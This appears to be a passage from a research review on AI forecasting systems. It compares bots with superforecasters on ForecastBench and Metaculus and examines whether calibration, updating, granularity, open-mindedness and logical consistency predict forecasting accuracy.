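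One of Chandak and colleagues' examples shows how this could happen. The model was asked which country would face a new 25% US tariff by 30 July 2025, and the correct answer was India. Before training, it answered South Korea with 85% confidence. Partway through training, it gave the same answer with 60% confidence, and later it gave another wrong answer with 30%. Training had lowered the model's confidence without bringing it closer to the right answer. In another example, the model's reasoning improved. Asked who would give Harvard a one-week deadline to hand over records, it first named the homeland security secretary, who appeared in the articles. After training, it identified that the question referred to the secretary of state and correctly named Marco Rubio.

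*LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a 2026 survey, points out that nobody has tested whether these gains carry over to tournaments against experts or to trading with real money.

### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

ForecastBench has two kinds of question. *Dataset questions* come from statistical series, such as whether an interest rate will rise by a certain date. *Market questions* come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had accuracy statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. The best was from Cassi AI, and the others were from xAI and Google DeepMind. The test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi's system, but a high p-value does not show that the accuracies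 are equal.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputed the comparison eight days later. It pointed out that the human forecasts all date from July 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. The superforecasters also worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. This matters because frequent revision was one of the strongest predictors of accuracy in the Good Judgment Project, and forecasters can't benefit from it in a contest that takes one forecast per person. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, but the Forecasting Research Institute itself warns that its statistical adjustment for different questions becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026.

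Good Judgment also asked whether the systems were forecasting or just repeating market prices. On market questions, forecasters get a recent price, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined this using 423,396 forecasts. ForecastBench runs its own simple models with and without the price. On the Brier Index, where always forecasting 50% scores 50, these models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price exactly would have scored 70.9.

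Dominus reports that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market price, and that none did demonstrably better after correction for multiple tests. The comparison seems slightly unfair to the entrants, because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while they saw one from ten days earlier. The later price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.077 against 0.084 for the earlier one. Measured against the price entrants saw, 75% of the 273 entries on the leaderboard did no better than they would have by copying it.

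Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with Brier scores 0.022 and 0.017 better than the market's. Dominus argues that these two results need no correction for multiple tests because other people had singled them out beforehand. That is fair for the superforecasters, who were the human standard from the start, but less convincing for Cassi, which drew attention because it ranked first on largely the same data. The superforecasters' result is also fragile because it rests on 57 questions that 39 people answered on a single day.

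Superforecasters also saw the market prices, and some mentioned them in their explanations. A score on market questions therefore measures what a forecaster, human or model, adds to the market's forecast.

### Live contests against professionals

Metaculus runs a stricter test called FutureEval. Bots and a team of ten professional forecasters answer the same questions about future events, and the bots cannot see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combines the ten best bots into a team by taking the median of their forecasts on yes/no questions. It selects these bots by their results on other questions, so lucky forecasts on the questions used to compare the teams cannot affect which bots are selected.

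The table shows the bot team's average score per question against the professionals. The confidence intervals come from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*, and the latest score comes from Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. Scores depend on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A score of −20 means roughly that the bots gave the outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did.

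| Season | Bot team's score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | includes 0 (p = 0.935) |

The professionals' lead had almost disappeared by 2026. Good Judgment wrote in July that the professionals had won every season by a large margin, before Metaculus had published the spring results. Individual professionals still did well. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, but only four did in summer. In spring, the professional team scored better than the bot team on 64% of questions, but the bot team won many of its questions by larger margins.

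These results are stronger evidence of near-parity than ForecastBench's, because the humans and bots forecast at the same time and no answers could leak. But they cover only about a hundred questions a season, at least in spring, and most of those resolved within a few months, so they provide little evidence about forecasts several years ahead.

### Which parts of a forecasting system matter?

Developers rarely publish *ablations*, tests that remove one part of a system and measure how much worse it performs. The table lists the most direct comparisons. Their results are in different units, so they cannot be ranked against one another.

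| Component | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Search | A system called AIA Forecaster with and without it, on live questions | Brier score 3.6 times as high without search |
| Retrieved news | Five excerpts or none, across several models | Accuracy 9% to 18% higher with news |
| Aggregation | The best bot alone or teams of two to ten, spring 2026 | −4.51 alone, about −2 in teams |
| Recalibration | Bots' yes/no forecasts from early 2025, before and after | Brier score 0.016 lower after |
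| Outcome training | GPT-OSS-120B before and after, on past questions | Metaculus baseline score up from 38.6 to 45.8 |

Search has the largest effect, but part of it may come from finding other people's forecasts. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system forecast US interest-rate decisions about as well as the market did. In its explanation for one meeting, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". No ablation separates the effect of reading news from the effect of looking up market prices.

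Combining forecasts helps only if the individual forecasts are good. In spring, Metaculus found little difference between teams of two and ten bots, but larger teams did worse. In summer, the ten-bot team did almost as well as the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

Recalibration usually means *Platt scaling*, which adjusts the log odds of every forecast by the same formula:

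new log odds = a + b × old log odds.

Developers choose a and b to fit past results. With a = 0 and b = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%. If b were between 0 and 1 instead, the forecast would move toward 50%. As long as b is positive, the forecasts stay in the same order. Platt scaling can therefore correct over- or underconfidence, but it cannot help a model tell likely events from unlikely ones.

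The underlying model also matters a great deal. *AI forecasting in 2026* concludes that it was the biggest factor in the first four seasons, when simple bots built on frontier models often finished in the top five. By fall 2025, most developers used such models, and the software around them began to make a difference. The top five bots then beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which the review equates to about nine months of model progress. This gap probably overstates the benefit of good software, because the top five bots were partly lucky. The benefit also seems to vary with the model, since the written record in Murphy's forecaster helped two models but not a third.

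Outcome training does not seem to be necessary for top accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute's description of Cassi's system includes search, filtering, several models and a final model that reviews their reasoning, but no training on outcomes. Outcome training has mainly brought open models close to frontier ones. Mantic's trained version of GPT-OSS-120B matched Gemini 3 Pro in a backtest, and Mantic values it partly because its errors differ from those of other models, which makes it useful in combination with them. Nobody seems to have published results from outcome training on a leading proprietary model.

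### Do the habits of good forecasters emerge?

Rewarding a model for accuracy could teach it to use finer probabilities, revise its forecasts sensibly and look for contrary evidence. There is little sign so far that it does, mostly because researchers have not measured these habits before and after training.

The reward for finer probabilities is very weak. In the earlier example, forecasting 63% instead of rounding to 60% gained only 0.0009 on average, and it would take about 4,100 such questions for that gain to reach twice its standard error. In Chandak and colleagues' published examples, the fully trained model's probabilities are all multiples of 10%, whereas the original model sometimes wrote 85% or 95%. There are too few examples to establish a trend, but none shows the trained model making finer distinctions.

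For revision, there is one indirect result. Chandak and colleagues tested whether the model's probabilities for related events were consistent. One check requires that

P(A) = P(B) × P(A if B) + P(not B) × P(A if not B).

The right-hand side is the average forecast the model would hold after learning whether B happened, so this is the martingale property for a single piece of news. Violations fell by 18% or 19% after training, depending on the measure. But violations of most other rules also fell, and the model got worse at making the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. Across all ten checks, violations fell by 15% on one measure and 4% on the other in the detailed results, much less than the 44% and 19% in the paper's main text. The martingale check also concerns hypothetical news. During training, the model made one forecast per question, so it was never rewarded for revising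 well.

The model also could not learn to look for contrary evidence, because software chose its articles. *FutureWorld* makes the same criticism of Turtel and colleagues' training. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) instead trains a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters to do its own searching, restricted to information from before a cutoff date. The reward is one minus the Brier score. The questions come from Polymarket and exclude any that traders had already priced below 10% or above 90%.

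This kind of training could teach a model to search for reasons it might be wrong, since finding them would improve its forecasts. It could also teach the model to find an old market price and stop there. Both would raise the reward, so to tell which the model had learned, researchers would have to count its searches for evidence against its current forecast, both before and after training.

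## What do the three traits reveal that stated confidence and abstention do not?

The usual tests of stated confidence and abstention ask each question once, so they cannot show what evidence a model looked for or how it would respond to new information. Tests of the other three traits can, but models can pass some of them without having the skill being tested.

| Measure | What testers observe | Do testers need true answers? | What can fake a good result | What it alone can reveal |
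|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The probability a model writes beside its answer | Yes | Writing the average accuracy every time, which gives good calibration | Numbers too high or too low for a reader to rely on |
| Abstention | Which questions a model declines, and at what penalty | Yes | Declining more questions of every kind | A model that answers even when its own confidence is too low |
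| Granularity | How much worse forecasts get after rounding or shuffling | Yes | Random digits, if testers only count distinct values | Precise-looking numbers whose last digits mean nothing |
| Updating | A series of forecasts on the same question | Not for predictable drift, but yes for moving too little | Never revising, which produces no drift | Forgotten evidence, even when every single forecast is calibrated |
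| Active open-mindedness | What a model searches for, and how it responds to objections | No, but they must know which objections are sound | Writing counterarguments that don't affect the forecast | Evidence the model could have found but never looked for |

Developers can unintentionally make a model's confidence look more fine-grained than it is. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its confidence and added slight random noise to the target values. On trivia questions, the model then used 81 different confidence values, compared with 12 when trained without the noise. The noise did not measurably improve calibration or discrimination.

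Refusal counts can also be misleading. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), most refusals were on questions that involved looking up words in a text, and most of those refusals were about copyright rather than ignorance. Anthropic's models and Gemini 3 almost never refused and instead stated lower confidence, so counting refusals would make them look unaware of their limits.

Forgotten evidence is the least obvious entry in the table. Suppose a question starts at even odds, and a model reads one new article a day and forgets all the earlier ones. Each article independently points to the right answer 80% of the time. The model's daily forecast is always 80% or 20%, and it is calibrated, but it jumps by 60 percentage points whenever two articles in a row disagree. A model that remembered two articles would forecast 94% or 6% when they agreed and 50% when they didn't. Its expected Brier score would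 be 0.12 instead of 0.16.

### An invented case

In this example, testers first ask a hypothetical model single questions and supply all the articles it needs. They then follow its forecasts over time and let it do its own research.

| Measure | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | States 94% for half its answers and 56% for the rest, and is right exactly that often | Pass |
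| Abstention | When told to answer only above 75%, answers the first half and declines the rest | Pass |
| Granularity | Loses 0.0016 in Brier score when testers round its forecasts to the nearest 10% | Pass |
| Updating | Moves from 50% to 60% or 40% when the news justifies 80% or 20% | Fail |
| Active open-mindedness | Searches only for evidence that supports its current view | Fail |

For a question that starts at 50%, the squared changes should add up to 0.25 on average by the time the answer is known. This model's changes add up to 0.21, with 0.01 from the news and 0.20 from the outcome. The shortfall doesn't show until the questions resolve, because until then the squared change of 0.01 exactly matches the fall in uncertainty from 0.25 to 0.24, and the revision looks like a sensible response to weak news. A calibration test on the revised forecasts would also catch the fault, because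 events the model puts at 60% happen 80% of the time.

The one-sided search is harder to detect. Suppose the supporting articles alone justify a forecast of 60%. A search for contrary evidence would find some in half of all cases, lowering the forecast to 30%, and find none in the other half, raising it to 90%. A model that never runs this search says 60% every time, and the events happen 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.24, but searching would have improved the score to 0.15. The forecasts alone cannot show that this information was available, but a record of the model's searches would show that it never looked for contrary evidence.

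*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) reports a milder, real example of a problem that only a series of forecasts can show. As one trained model researched 229 ForecastBench questions, its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183. The change in score may be due to chance, but the model became more confident without becoming more accurate.

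### Does one kind of self-knowledge carry over to another?

If one skill produced good results on all five measures, testers could use one measure and infer the rest. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth studied two tasks that seem to need the same knowledge. In the first, a model answered a question and stated its confidence. In the second, it had to choose which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly. They trained GPT-4.1-mini on one or both tasks, using general knowledge, mathematics and trivia, and then tested it on new subjects. The table shows the AUROC of its stated confidence.

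| Test | Before training | Trained to state confidence | Trained to compare questions | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Medicine | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Law | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

Training models to compare questions did not improve their stated confidence, or vice versa. Training on both tasks worked best for GPT-4.1-mini. In Llama 3.1 70B, joint training also improved stated confidence but made comparisons slightly worse than training on comparisons alone. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that models learn the two tasks as separate routines. The routines could still draw on the same internal signal, since brief fine-tuning may mainly teach a model how to produce one kind of output.

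Models also make poor use of their stated confidence when deciding whether to abstain. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that a correct answer earned 1 point, a mistake lost between 0.1 and 100 points, and abstaining earned nothing. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. But the models abstained hardly more often as the penalty rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide.

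On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, software that applied the right threshold to each model's stated confidence improved all ten scores at penalties of 10 or more. Every score still stayed below zero, so declining every question would have scored better. The models did not act on their stated confidence, and that confidence was also too high.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Kumaran and colleagues that confidence predicts abstention, but both results can hold if confidence influences which questions a model declines and the stakes barely influence how many. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that confidence predicted whether a model would later stand by its answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. A model whose confidence and abstention agree may therefore be consistent without being well informed.

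Transfer between subjects can also be partial. Outcome training on forecasts improved calibration on factual tests, and with RLCR and EpiCaR, discrimination transferred to new subjects better than calibration did. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found the reverse in a model trained on two scientific fields, which stayed calibrated in a third but lost much of its ability to tell true claims from false ones there. The base rate in that study was 50%, so a model could stay calibrated in an unfamiliar field just by keeping its forecasts near 50%.

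In people, different kinds of good judgment are related, but only loosely. Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *How generalizable is good judgment?*, gave reasoning tasks to superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates. One task described a patient who probably had one disease but might have another. Participants chose between a test that was more likely to come back positive for the favored disease and one that was better at telling the two diseases apart. The second was the right choice, and 77% of superforecasters chose it, compared with 63% of ordinary forecasters and 54% of students. Superforecasters were also more likely to solve problems that required Bayes' rule.

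Yet the correlations between individual skills averaged only 0.20, so one skill accounted for about 4% of the variation in another. A combined score correlated much more strongly with being a superforecaster (0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other), but this compares an elite, highly educated group with students, so it may partly reflect intelligence or training. Testers who want to know whether a person or a model has a particular skill should measure it directly.

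### Can logical consistency stand in for accuracy?

Many forecasts take years to resolve, but testers can check at once whether a model's forecasts contradict one another. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models groups of related questions and applied ten rules of probability. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning the same election, someone could bet against both forecasts and profit whoever won. The researchers used this guaranteed profit as a measure of inconsistency. If p is the forecast for an event and q the forecast for its opposite, the profit is

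−2 × ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 for forecasts of 50% and 60%, and the researchers set that value as the limit for passing. OpenAI's o1-mini exceeded the limit on 58% of such pairs from prediction markets and forecasting sites.

The table shows how inconsistency correlated with the Brier score across forecasters built on eight models. A positive number means less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last row gives the same correlation for errors on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

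| Check | Rule | Market and forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = average forecast after learning B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | – | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| MMLU errors | – | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The conditional check's strong correlation probably overstates how well it would predict accuracy in new models, because it is the best of ten checks. All ten together did only slightly better than the general knowledge test. The expected-evidence check, which is the martingale property for one piece of news, was a poor predictor here. But its correlation on the first set of questions rose from 0.20 to 0.77 with a different measure of inconsistency, so that result is not stable either.

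Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found a stronger link using stock returns. One model gave a 40.00% chance to one range of returns, 38.33% to the next range, and 81.67% to the two combined. Anyone who bought bets on the two separate ranges at those odds and sold a bet on the combined range would gain 3.3 cents per dollar of payout, whatever the stock did. Across 15 models, the ranking by this guaranteed profit had a correlation of 0.91 with the ranking by Brier score. Consistency differed significantly in 101 of the 105 pairs of models, compared with 32 pairs for the Brier score. However, they did not control for general ability, and irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's forecasts ten times less consistent.

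Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. A model that assigns 100% probability to one absurd outcome gives forecasts that never contradict each other, and one that assigns 50% to every question passes several of the ten checks. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular checks, the forecasts did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other checks.

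Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, later improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts on related questions after reading the reasoning behind them. This cut inconsistency by 82% to 90% and lowered the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with only 2.7% when the second model didn't see the reasoning. An untrained model given the same job made the forecasts fully consistent but 4% less accurate. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from combining the evidence behind related forecasts, and contradictions seem useful mainly as a sign that some of that evidence is missing.

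### What would show that a trait adds information?

A trait measure is most useful if it predicts accuracy that cheaper tests do not. Researchers could test this by measuring many models and fitting

later Brier score = a + b × trait + c × general capability + d × calibration error + error.

The trait adds information if b is clearly different from zero and the formula predicts the scores of new models better with the trait than without it. Researchers would need about 87 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 after the two controls, or about 31 for a correlation of 0.5. Models from the same developer often share training data, so the actual numbers would be higher.

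Every model should forecast the same unresolved questions with the same search tools, and researchers should measure the trait on a separate set. Several things could otherwise produce a misleading result:

- **General capability.** *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models act more consistently on a single underlying belief. Almost any sign of good judgment may therefore go with accuracy.
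- **The mix of questions.** *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers a test in which half the events have a 50% base rate and half a 5% base rate. Someone who always gives the base rate scores 0.149, and perfect foresight about the rare events improves this only to 0.125.
- **Different training dates.** A newer model may have read about events that an older one has to predict.
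- **Controlling for too much.** If open-mindedness makes a model more accurate by improving its calibration, holding calibration fixed will hide the benefit. The test can show whether a trait adds information, but not whether it helps.

No published study appears to have run this test in full. He and colleagues came fairly close with regressions in which Martingale Scores further from zero were still associated with worse Brier scores after controlling for the model, the prompt, the type of problem or the method of reasoning. But they studied only six models and did not control for calibration. Controlling for the model also means comparing different setups of the same model, which cannot show whether the score identifies better models.

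*Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (Jenkins and Cardei, 2026) tested whether updating predicts accuracy when starting accuracy is held fixed. Seven models forecast 40 past events, first with no evidence, then with background, then with a short summary of facts, and finally with a fuller analysis. The researchers measured how far each forecast moved toward the truth per step up to the summary, and used this to predict the final Brier score. The coefficient was −0.506 on its own and −1.655 after they controlled for the starting Brier score, so faster movement toward the truth went with lower (better) final Brier scores.

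This evidence is weaker than it looks because where a forecast started and how far it moved together determine where it was after the second step. If the forecasts had then stopped changing, with about 55% on the actual outcome, arithmetic alone would give a coefficient of about −1.8. Jenkins and Cardei acknowledge that such persistence could explain part of the link. A fairer test would measure updating on one set of questions and accuracy on another.

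Their study also shows that evidence can easily leak the answer. When the model that wrote the evidence had access to the outcome, the forecasts moved about 3.5 times as far toward the truth as when it didn't, although an audit found explicit leaks in under 2% of the material. Weaker evidence in the second case may explain some of that gap. When the evidence-writing model had no access to the outcomes, no measure of updating speed reliably ranked the seven models by final accuracy. Differences between questions accounted for 85% of the variation in final Brier scores, and differences between models for only 0.5%.

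### What does a displayed confidence change for users?

An ordinary user sees only an answer and perhaps a number or label beside it, not these tests. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 US adults one chatbot conversation about gardening, mathematics or medication, with either a right or a wrong answer. Most participants also saw high or low confidence, expressed as a label, a speech bubble, a percentage or a phrase. The researchers varied the confidence independently of the answer, so it didn't indicate whether the answer was right.

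People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. Ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Both effects were small, but stating a wrong answer confidently could still cancel out whatever made people doubt it.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right. Their trust rose by 0.45 points on average if it was and fell by 1.42 points if it wasn't, and the type of indicator no longer made a significant difference. Trust fell further among people who had seen high confidence, perhaps partly because their trust had started higher. Each person saw only one conversation, so nobody could learn whether the indicator was reliable. The experiment therefore cannot show whether calibrated confidence would help regular users make better decisions.

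People also disagree about what a confidence percentage means. In interviews with eight users, some took it as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One assumed that high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer, so they didn't need to check it again.

Abstention doesn't seem to make a model's other answers more convincing. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants did not infer that a system that sometimes refused to answer was more confident when it did.

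In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways to check an answer. Searching online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common. Users might therefore benefit more from a list of the evidence a model found for and against its answer than from a more precise confidence percentage, but the experiment did not include such a list.
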